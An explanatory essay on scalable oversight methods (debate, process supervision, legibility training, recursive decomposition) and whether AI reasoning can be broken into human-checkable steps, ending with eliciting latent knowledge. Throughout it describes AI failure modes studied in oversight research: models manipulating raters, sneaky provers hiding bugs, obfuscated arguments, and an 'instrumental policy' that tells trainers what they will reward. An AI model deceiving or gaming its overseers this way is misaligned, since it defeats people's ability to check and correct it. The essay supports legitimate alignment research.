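# The assumption that humans can check each step in scalable oversight

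## Where each proposal relies on a human check

Scalable oversight is a group of methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to evaluate directly. These methods are needed because of how developers train AI. A model produces outputs, something scores them, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that this score, called the training signal, has to come from somewhere. In Go, a program can count the points. For most other tasks, a person supplies the signal by demonstrating the task or judging the model's attempts.

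*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network as "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do them or take in enough to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting several years to see how the economy turned out would give a signal, but far too slowly to train on. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a model that optimises hard for ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate the raters. Because training rewards bad behaviour that the judge fails to notice, a poor judge does more harm than just slowing the model's learning.

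Suppose a coding model submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program, with thousands of lines. No reviewer has time to read it in full. A reviewer with an hour can skim it, run the tests and approve it, but if approval is the training signal, the model learns to write code that passes an hour of skimming. Four proposals try to help the reviewer by replacing the question of whether the whole change is correct with smaller questions. All four rely on a person to check something, but they differ considerably in where that check happens.

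### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, perhaps under the instruction to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing. The verdict is the training signal. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

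In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work through the pull request as a debate in which one debater writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function line by line and arrives at the right value. The reviewer picks out one line of that trace, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), and says the library does not behave that way. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version from the one in the documentation. The human judge can then settle the debate by looking up the version number.

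All the objections and replies that the two debaters could have raised form an argument tree, in which a claim is broken into subclaims, and those are broken down again until the pieces are small enough to judge. The pieces at the bottom are called leaves. A debate follows one path down the tree, and the judge checks only the leaf at the end. Here the judge looks up a version number, and the result decides the reward for thousands of lines of code. This is reasonable only if the reviewing debater picked its strongest objection and the coding debater gave its strongest reply. If both debaters were weak, the judge would be right about the library but would learn very little about the pull request.

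Although each debate needs only a single verdict, Irving and colleagues expected human time to be too scarce for people to judge every debate. They suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

### Process supervision

In process supervision, a person checks the solution itself, step by step from the start. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to competition mathematics. A model writes a solution with one step per line, and a person labels each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. Neutral steps are subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. A second model, the process reward model, learns to predict these labels. It can then score solutions that no person has checked by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying the probabilities. A solution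 with twenty steps, each rated 99 per cent likely to be correct, scores about 82 per cent.

Outcome supervision, the older alternative, checks only the final answer, so it accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Labelling each step fixes this but takes a lot of human work. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Those labels are the only human judgement in the system, and the reward model extends them to new cases.

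For the pull request, the coding model would have to explain in writing why the change works: this function receives an empty file, the library call returns an empty list, so the loop ends at once. An annotator marks each line, but the claim about the library is one among hundreds, and no opponent points to it. An annotator who does not know that production runs an older version of the library will mark the claim positive, and every later line may follow correctly from it.

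In 2023 Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate the labelling. Researchers have since found several partial ones. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists methods that construct step labels automatically, and recent work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human annotators. It also notes that for agents, meaning models that take actions over many steps, it is often unclear whether one action was correct, so researchers estimate this from how the whole attempt turned out, which is again a check on the outcome. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise counts ambiguous intermediate steps among the method's open difficulties. Much software work is probably closer to the agent case than to algebra. For example, deleting a configuration file halfway through a change can be right or wrong depending on what the model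 does next.

### Legibility training

Writing is legible if a given reader can easily follow and check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train this property directly, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round of training, a small model, the verifier, first learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the prover (a thousand times larger in one pairing), then writes solutions. It earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier also trains on these solutions, so it gets practice with the prover's latest attempts to mislead it.

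No person judges anything inside this loop. Afterwards, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds per solution to say whether it was correct. The method still relies on human checking indirectly, because its usefulness for oversight depends on whether people can also check the text that a small model can check.

In the pull request example, the sneaky prover would write changes with a well-hidden bug, such as an unstated dependence on the newer library version. The helpful prover would learn to make such dependences obvious, perhaps by stating the required version at the top, which would make the human reviewer's job easier. But training requires labels showing which changes contain bugs. In the mathematics experiment, an answer key supplied the labels. A test suite that could supply them for large pull requests would already have largely solved the reviewer's problem. Kirchner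 and colleagues left settings without known answers to future work, so for now the method's use in those settings depends on whether a habit of clear writing, learned on problems with an answer key, carries over to problems without one.

### Recursive decomposition

The remaining proposal is a family of three related ideas in which people get help from AI systems that they, or earlier versions of the same process, have trained.

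Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification for tasks beyond human scale. A person splits a question that is too big to answer into subquestions, and copies of the current model answer these. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question, and the model trains to give that answer directly. The cycle repeats with a slightly better model and somewhat larger questions. At the start the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer unaided, and everything it learns later builds on those. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

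The method therefore relies on human judgement to choose the subquestions, answer the smallest ones, and combine the answers. OpenAI explicitly assumes that people can do the small tasks, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. An engineer reviewing the pull request might ask separately whether the login code still rejects expired passwords, whether the database keeps its format, and whether the change relies on outside libraries. The question about libraries leads to the version number. But the engineer or one of the model's copies has to think to ask it, whereas an opponent in a debate would have a motive to bring it up.

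In the first experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written algorithm in place of a person. They said the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a person scores finished work with help from AI assistants. Developers first train a model on a task that people can evaluate alone, such as summarising what a function does. That model then helps people evaluate a second model on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For the pull request, the reviewer would read separate assistants' reports on test results, library versions and what each file now does, then score the whole change. Leike and colleagues assume that for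 many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They warn that if the reports leave out some aspect of the work, that aspect can drift in any direction during training. They also warn that small errors by the early assistants might grow as they pass up the chain, which they leave as an open question.

Both methods draw on an idealised model called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes explained it as one model of a good answer, namely what a person would say if they could put subquestions to copies of themselves, who could put subquestions to further copies, and so on. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a target. Christiano and colleagues hope that amplification, if all goes well, produces a model that approximates such an exponentially large team. In HCH, one copy of the engineer reads the question about the pull request, hundreds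 of others each look at a single function, and one looks up the library version. No copy reads the whole change. People do all the reasoning, without any AI system, so a wrong final answer means that they split the question badly, answered a subquestion wrongly or combined the answers wrongly.

The course notes *AGISF Week 4*, from a 2023 AI safety course in Paris, describe a related method used in practice. An OpenAI project summarised books by summarising small parts, then summarising the summaries until one remained. Most of the summaries were good, but the notes warn that the method can lose the high-level plot.

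### What the 2018 theorem promises

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to argue that so little human judging could accomplish so much. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P consists of the problems that such an algorithm can solve unaided.

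A larger class, NP, contains the problems where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that such an algorithm can check. The standard example is deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, a number with 91 digits, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. But checking a proposed assignment takes only one pass through the formula. Similarly, a single AI system that proposes answers to a judge may do work that the judge could never do, as long as the judge can check the result.

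Adding a second debater lets the judge settle harder questions. The first debater must now have a statement that holds up against every possible reply. With more turns, there must be a statement such that for every reply there is a further statement, and so on, as in a chess problem that asks for mate in several moves. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this kind of debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer.

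Their example is a debate about counting primes. A debater, Alice, claims to know exactly how many prime numbers lie below 2¹⁰⁰. There are about 10³⁰ candidates, too many for the judge to check. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests that one number for primality. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win. Amplification offers a similar promise, because PSPACE is also the class of problems that a recursion of polynomial depth can solve.

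Irving and colleagues called these results only analogies, and the results rest on demanding assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is an algorithm that always answers the final question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, since real debaters can run into obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain an error neither side can find. Leike and colleagues take some comfort from the widespread belief that P and NP differ, which would mean that checking a solution is easier than finding one for many problems. But that belief concerns problems that have an efficient check by definition, so it leaves open whether a pull request or an economic policy has one.

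Debate, process supervision, legibility training and recursive decomposition all assume that a hard judgement can be reduced to steps that a person could, in principle, check correctly. This assumption combines several distinct conditions, and its proponents acknowledge it openly. Sam Bowman, who has worked on debate with colleagues at New York University and Anthropic, said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the approach does not work if even the simplest argument for a correct answer is too complex for any human judge. The hope, Bowman said, is that every answer people rely on comes down to a context in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct".

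## What it means for a step to be checkable in principle

The claim that a person could check an AI's argument in principle combines six conditions, and an argument can meet five of them but fail the sixth. The exact definitions assume a fixed set of questions, one judge, and an AI with limited computing power. The judge can answer a leaf question with "true", "false" or "can't tell". The cases below are artificial because real failures usually involve several conditions at once.

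### The six conditions

The existence condition holds if, for every question in the set, at least one argument tree for the correct answer has only leaves that the judge can verify. Suppose two models watch a coin land heads in a room with no recording. The condition fails because every argument for "heads" ends in "I saw it", which the judge cannot verify. This is the only problem in the example. The argument is one line long and gives the model's real reason, the other model could immediately identify it as false if it were, and the judge rightly answers "can't tell".

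The length condition holds if, whenever such a tree exists, the AI has enough computing power to write one out, or to explore as much of it as the scheme requires. Suppose a model has learned from examples to predict the final total of a chain of 10³⁰ small additions, but not any of the running totals. A child could check any single addition, so a suitable tree exists. But the model can't write it out, and it can't split the chain in half for a debate, because it doesn't know the total at the midpoint. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a more realistic version, in which an AI answers quickly using rules of thumb from its training, while the argument a person could follow is about as long as the training dataset.

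The flaw-finding condition holds if someone in the scheme can locate an error in every flawed argument the AI could make, including arguments built to be hard to fault. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those steps is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to find a factor. A judge can follow a short argument for the true answer, which consists of a test for primes and a proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, but they found less obvious versions of it in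 debates about physics problems.

The composition condition holds if an argument's conclusion is correct whenever each of its steps is correct on its own. Suppose someone defends a pull request in two steps, first that one function returns the length of a pipe, and then that a second function converts a length into a price. Both steps are true, but the first function works in metres and the second expects feet, so the price is wrong. An opponent may see the problem and still have no false step to point to. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, the honest side couldn't answer a misleading implication because the rules made them pick a single claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano added a question about which answer the claims best support together. The link between the steps then becomes another step that the judge has to get right.

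The correspondence condition holds if, for every answer under review, the steps shown to the judge are the ones that produced it. A model might recall that 17 × 24 is 408 and then write out a correct long multiplication. Every line is correct, but the model didn't use those lines to reach the answer. This hardly matters for multiplication, but it does matter when developers want to know how the model will behave next time, because a model that works from memory may recall a wrong answer just as readily. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the phrase "verifiability without transparency" for deciding whether to accept a claim by checking its content, with no access to how the model arrived at it.

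The judgement condition holds if, whenever the judge answers "true" or "false" to a leaf question the AI could choose to ask, the answer is correct. In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people quickly accept that the ball costs 10p, although it costs 5p. If a debate ends on that claim, an opponent who points out the error can still lose. Good average accuracy isn't enough to meet the condition. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training an AI for human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge who answers 99% of random questions correctly may therefore face mostly questions like the 1% they get wrong.

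### Two factored cognition hypotheses

The factored cognition hypothesis is the informal idea that people can do any task by splitting it into smaller tasks, and splitting those again, until one person can do each of the smallest. Its precise form is different for debate and for HCH, an imaginary tree of people who consult copies of themselves.

For debate, the existence condition is the hypothesis that every question has an argument tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. Each statement has a difficulty for the judge, scaled so that the hardest statement the judge can verify has difficulty 1. The honest debater chooses a tree, and the opponent steers the debate to its hardest leaf. If both play perfectly, the honest debater can win exactly when some tree for the correct answer has no leaf with difficulty above 1.

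The answers that meet this test form layers. The bottom layer contains the statements the judge can verify directly. A statement belongs to the next layer if it follows from statements in the bottom layer and the judge can directly verify that it does. Each further layer builds on those below it in the same way.

The hypothesis for HCH is that the tree of people returns the correct answer to every question. These people start with only the question and have to find the argument themselves. For example, the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes multiplies together all the primes on any finite list and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so none of its prime factors are on the list. A school student can check each step, but few students who had never seen the proof would think to ask whether they could use a finite list of primes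 to construct a new one.

This makes the HCH form stronger. If HCH answers a question correctly for good reasons, its subquestions and answers form roughly a tree of steps that people could handle. But such a tree can exist without anyone in HCH finding it. People often learn which subquestion to ask only after answering several unhelpful ones, and someone with an hour can do this only a few times. HCH's size may make up for some of this. If each person asks two others, a tree 99 levels deep contains about 10³⁰ people, enough to try a huge number of poor decompositions alongside the good one. How much this would help is an open question.

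Debate still requires finding the tree, but leaves that to the AI. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory mostly skipped this step. In their model, as in the original one, a winning strategy exists for the correct answer, but the debaters don't know at the start what will convince the judge and have to learn it from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters learn to answer after a fixed number of mistakes, but that opposed debaters never learn to answer.

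### Who "the human" is

Whether a step is checkable depends on who checks it. One example is a short proof about matrices, which are grids of numbers that transform lists of numbers called vectors. The proof shows that for any 7-by-7 matrix T of real numbers, no power of T² + T + I is zero, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

1. Because 7 is odd, T multiplies some non-zero vector by a real number λ.
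2. T² + T + I therefore multiplies that vector by λ² + λ + 1.
3. This number equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, so it is always positive.
4. However many times one applies T² + T + I, the vector never becomes zero.

An argument has to be longer when the judge knows less. A mathematician can treat all four steps as leaves. A layperson who remembers school algebra can verify step 3 but probably not step 1. To convince that person, the AI would have to explain matrices, vectors and why the number 7 being odd matters, which could take several chapters of a textbook.

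A layperson may have no argument to follow. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they could defend with an explicit argument a layperson could verify. An expert may trust a concept because of long experience with it, which doesn't break down into steps.

A team with a year to spend can check more steps. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of deciding whether an injury resulted from medical malpractice, which can require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A doctor and a lawyer could decide this together, but each would have to rely on the other's conclusions, so the composition condition also applies within the team. Such a team is also far too slow to provide hundreds of thousands of training labels.

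On the most generous reading, "the human" is an idealised person. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* considers defining the right answer as what someone would say with access to all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in seeing their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The existence condition is easy to meet for such a person. The extended Church-Turing thesis holds, roughly, that ordinary computers can efficiently imitate any physical process of computation. If so, this person could follow whatever the AI does in small steps. But working through every multiplication in a neural network would show only what the network outputs, not whether the output is true.

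Theorists tend to use a similar idealisation, representing the person as a human-judgement oracle that answers any question in a single step. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer as the one the oracle gives, so the judgement condition is true by definition.

Real judges are less capable than the oracle, and experiments can overstate their ability. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers the intuition that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability but amplify the biases of those below it. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. It found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. For training, the steps must be checkable by people whom developers can hire in large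 numbers, and evidence about more capable people supports a weaker claim.

### Checking, understanding and producing

Checking a claim means reaching the right verdict on it for good reasons. Understanding it means seeing why it is true, and producing it means finding the argument for it. Someone can verify step 3 of the matrix proof without understanding the theorem or being able to produce the proof.

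Scalable oversight depends on arguments being easier to check than to produce. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that a sufficiently strong judge can follow arguments that they could not have come up with. A drawback is that a judge can also check steps without understanding the whole argument, since a debate judge sees only a small part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem that efficient debate can settle, the number of steps the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

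A judge in that position has reason to accept the answer because a capable opponent found nothing worse to attack, but has no idea why the answer is true. This is well short of the full understanding Bowman hoped for in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Philosophers of mathematics have a related worry about surveyability, which is whether a person can take in a proof as a whole. In debate, the judge's confidence depends on the flaw-finding condition, and the judge can't tell whether that condition holds by looking at a single leaf.

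### Failures that show and quiet failures

A good checking scheme should have two properties from the theory of proofs, completeness and soundness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines them for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that if the claim is true, Alice can win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the rules honestly, whatever Alice does.

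Zhang and colleagues extend both properties to human checkers who sometimes make mistakes. In their example, an organiser looks for clashes in a conference schedule by checking requirements drawn at random from a complete list. If a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of the requirements and the organiser carries out 99 per cent of checks correctly, their formula gives the schedule at most a 90.1 per cent chance of passing each check. The chance of it passing 29 checks in a row is then below 5 per cent. But a perfect schedule must pass the same 29 checks, and it does so only about 75 per cent of the time if every mistake causes a rejection. More checks would improve soundness but reduce completeness.

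When completeness fails, as it does with failures of existence and length, a true claim can't be defended and the scheme loses some of its usefulness. If the scheme is allowed to return no answer, people can usually see that it hasn't settled the question. But if the rules force a choice between two opposing answers, a true answer that nobody can defend loses to a false one, and people are unlikely to notice the failure.

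A quiet failure occurs when a false claim passes the check, so nothing signals the error. This can happen because flaw-finding or composition fails, or because a judge wrongly accepts a leaf. Bowkis and colleagues draw the same contrast for a programme in which AI agents research how to make their successors safe. The programme might find no solution, and the researchers would know that they had failed. Or it might produce a convincing safety assessment with an undetected error, and the researchers would be confident that they had succeeded. In most fields later work exposes such errors, but here developers might deploy a dangerous system first.

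Designers can sometimes make a hidden failure visible. Li and colleagues imagine Alice claiming that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some conclusion. If Alice says that 66 do, and the conclusion lacks a majority, then at least 17 of the 66 are misreported, and Bob has about a one in four chance of catching one by checking a paper at random. If Alice says that exactly 50 do, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Their protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses. A truthful Alice also loses if her only argument rests on 50 papers out of 99, which makes the protocol less complete.

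### Which conditions each proposal needs

All four proposals rely on most of the conditions, but they place the burden on different participants.

| Condition | Debate | Process supervision | Legibility training | Recursive decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and in HCH people must also find the tree |
| Length | Yes, for the branches debaters must explore | Yes, for the full written solution | Yes, for a text the reader has time to finish | Yes, for the whole tree or a model's approximation of it |
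| Flaw-finding | Yes, by the opponent | Yes, by the annotator | Yes, by the reader once no answer key exists | Yes, by the people combining answers and their assistants |
| Composition | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the reader sees the whole text | Yes, at every level |
| Correspondence | No | Yes, if the aim is to train the reasoning itself | No | No, though HCH meets it automatically |
| Judgement | Yes, at any leaf where a debate could end | Yes, at every labelled step | Yes in use, while an answer key replaces it in training | Yes, when people split questions, answer them and combine the results |

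Debate doesn't require the stated steps to match the model's actual reasoning, because its aim is a correct answer. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to present an argument that differs from their own reasoning, since they must explain to the judge what they saw by instinct. In HCH the steps do match the reasoning, because the people's steps are the computation, but a model that learns to give HCH's answers directly may reach them in some other way. A mismatch is most serious for process supervision, because a model that guessed the answer and then wrote a flawless derivation would get the highest score.

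## Whether everything an AI knows can be broken into steps a person can check

The existence condition requires every correct answer to have an argument whose leaves a person can judge. Its best general defence comes from the theory of computation. The main objection is that much of what an AI knows comes from data that no person has taken in.

### The argument from simulation

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving respond to the complaint that an AI might do work that nobody could break into human-judgeable steps. Spelled out, with the last premise left implicit in the original, their argument runs:

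1. Whatever the AI does to reach its answer is a computation.
2. Human judgement is also a computation.
3. A Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that follows a table of rules to read and write one symbol at a time, can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. This is the extended Church-Turing thesis.
4. A person can carry out the steps of a Turing machine.

If all of this holds, a person could do what the AI did, one small step at a time, with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

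AI systems compute, since they run on ordinary chips. Philosophers dispute whether human judgement is only computation, but the argument could rest on the weaker claim that a patient person with pencil and paper can follow any table of rules. The thesis about Turing machines is a conjecture about the physical world, and quantum computers are the usual reason to doubt it. Lechner and colleagues allow for this by letting the simulating machine be a quantum computer. This exception makes little difference to AI that runs on conventional hardware.

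So the argument shows that humans could in principle follow any AI's reasoning. But even an idealised person who worked through every multiplication in a network would not know whether its answer was true.

The argument is most convincing when people already know how to do the task. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn writes a plan to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine them using a particular statistical model. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, and a large literature might raise thousands of such questions, but each is an ordinary question for an expert. The steps exist because the researcher wrote them down. In the formal work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a machine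 likewise follows written instructions and consults the human-judgement oracle when it needs to.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies proofs that a single AI gives to a weaker verifier, explicitly assumes that the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it. The paper leaves open what happens when the verifier has no description, and points out that people are in this situation when they train an AI on a task they don't know how to do.

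### What the extra steps cost

Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that their argument doesn't answer a weaker objection, which is that a polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and the version a person can judge takes 1,000 cubed, or a billion, steps. At ten seconds a step, one person working without a break would need about 317 years to check them all.

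Debate can remove most of the human work. In the basic protocol, one debater writes out the whole computation in steps a human can judge, the other points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of questions that need human judgement stays constant however long the computation is. The honest debater's work exceeds the length of the computation by at most a logarithmic factor.

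This moves the work from the judge to the AI. In the example, the judge spends ten seconds and the AI writes a billion steps, which a computer might manage. But if the AI's own solution takes a million steps, it would have to write the cube of that, or 10¹⁸ steps. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 32 years, so the length condition would fail even though the existence condition held.

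To study this gap, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle to their model, which stands for the AI's learned rules of thumb. The human-judgement oracle can now answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The second oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some to which the human oracle replies "I don't know". A function of the question's length gives the number of human-judgeable steps needed to break down one of the AI's answers.

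Suppose the AI's solution consists of 1,000 such answers, and each takes a million human-judgeable steps to unpack. Unpacking all of them takes a billion steps. If the opponent instead picks one suspicious answer and unpacks only that, the total falls to 1,001,000 steps. But this only works if the opponent can tell which of the 1,000 answers is false, and in the obfuscated arguments about prime factors it can't.

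The cost function assigns a cost to breaking down each answer from the AI's oracle into something a human can judge, so it assumes that such a breakdown, of some length, always exists. Brown-Cohen and Irving make this assumption because, they say, there would be no hope of doing anything useful without some such limit on how far the AI's oracle exceeds the human one.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks oversight is usually best viewed in terms of price. He focuses on an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could eventually understand by spending enough time on it. He considers this case more central than the one people often imagine, in which an extremely capable AI's actions have subtle properties that no human could understand. By understanding, he means being able to tell how good the AI's solution is, which doesn't require knowing the best solution.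 If a company has $100 million for oversight and its AI submits ten million pull requests, it can spend $10 on each, enough for a few minutes of an engineer's time. The company could afford a million-dollar investigation of one dangerous pull request, but it would need to know which one to investigate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate the problem with Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by slipping a few key phrases into legislation that others passed without seeing what it did. Expert lawyers with enough time could have found those phrases. But if an AI were trained to draft laws, paying experts to read every draft this closely would make each training example very expensive.

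Shlegeris's argument is strongest for the first AI systems that could transform the economy, which he expects not to be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a review costing as much as the whole AI project would miss a dangerous action by such a system. He accepts that, for arbitrarily subtle actions, it makes no practical difference whether a check is unaffordable or impossible.

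### Knowledge that comes from training

Lechner and colleagues start from the same extended Church-Turing thesis but draw a less comforting conclusion. If ordinary machines can efficiently simulate any physical computer, then even a superhuman AI has the limits of an ordinary computer. It is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE, yet the original theory of debate assumed that kind of computational advantage.

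Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Predicting these shapes looks like a problem of this very hard kind, but AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature, which are far from the worst cases. They conclude that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts about the world that people haven't learned.

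This exposes a weakness in the argument from simulation. A person who simulates AlphaFold takes its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, as given. The result is only credible if those weights capture something true about proteins, and simulating the model doesn't test that. An argument that they do might have to go back through the training data, which is why Brown-Cohen and Irving worry that an argument humans can judge could be as long as the dataset itself.

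Paul Christiano, who helped to develop both debate and amplification, described the problem in 2020 by distinguishing accessible from inaccessible information. He defined accessible information as the smallest set that is closed under two rules, meaning that applying either rule to members of the set never leads outside it:

- **Direct checking.** If a person can check a fact using information that is already accessible, the fact is accessible. One check at some point during training is enough.
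- **Transfer.** If the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides something else, that is accessible too. For example, a model that learns to predict the next hour may also predict next month correctly, although Christiano was unsure how often this would happen.

Everything else is inaccessible. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking. They can read a bank statement, but it may not show how much money they have. They can see what is on a computer's screen without knowing whether someone has broken into the computer. Christiano's most awkward example for debate is the difference between whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct, because a judge's verdict directly measures only whether the argument convinced the judge.

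A model may build inaccessible knowledge because that knowledge helps it predict accessible facts. For example, a detailed picture of a person's thoughts would help it predict their words. But reporting those thoughts in language people understand is an extra task, and nothing in the original training rewards the model for doing it well. Experts have the same difficulty justifying their intuitions.

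Developers could train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts anyway, rewarding correct answers where they can check and plausible ones where they can't. Christiano's main worry was that this would produce what he called the instrumental policy. A model with this policy predicts which answer its trainers will score highest and gives that answer. If Alice is unhappy but the trainers would believe she is happy, the model answers that she is happy.

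An honest model and an instrumental one could score equally well, and the instrumental one might be easier to learn. The instrumental model only has to replace each question with a question about the trainers, while the honest model must learn to translate its picture of Alice into words. Consistency checks make the instrumental policy harder to carry out, but a model that understands the checks can account for them.

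Christiano thought inaccessible knowledge would become dangerous if it gave a competitive advantage. He compared relying on accessible measures to running a company only by what is easy to measure. The company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. AI systems that could act on everything they knew might outcompete people who had to rely on the measurements.

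He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because they would eventually have to deal with knowledge that no tree of human questions and answers would produce. But he knew of no better method, and he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available.

### Asking the model what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the problem into a research challenge, usually shortened to ELK. In its main example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. But a plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake produces the same reassuring picture as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

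The predictor must in some sense "know" about the fake, since it forecasts what the camera will show after the swap. So developers attach a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it still answers truthfully in cases too complicated for people to follow.

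Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, so the training data can't distinguish between them. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

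Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a plausible case where it fails. One convincing failure is enough to reject a method. For example, the builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of. A reporter that imitates the observer gives a wrong answer, and training penalizes it. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, passes the training and still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

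Debate and amplification might teach people that missing physics. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these methods work as intended and produce AI assistants that do research and explain it honestly. They object that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may acquire knowledge more efficiently than research that people can follow. Training a future version of AlphaFold might take far fewer resources than training a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. If the explanations leave out some of what the predictor has learned, a reporter limited to what people could learn will miss some of the tampering.

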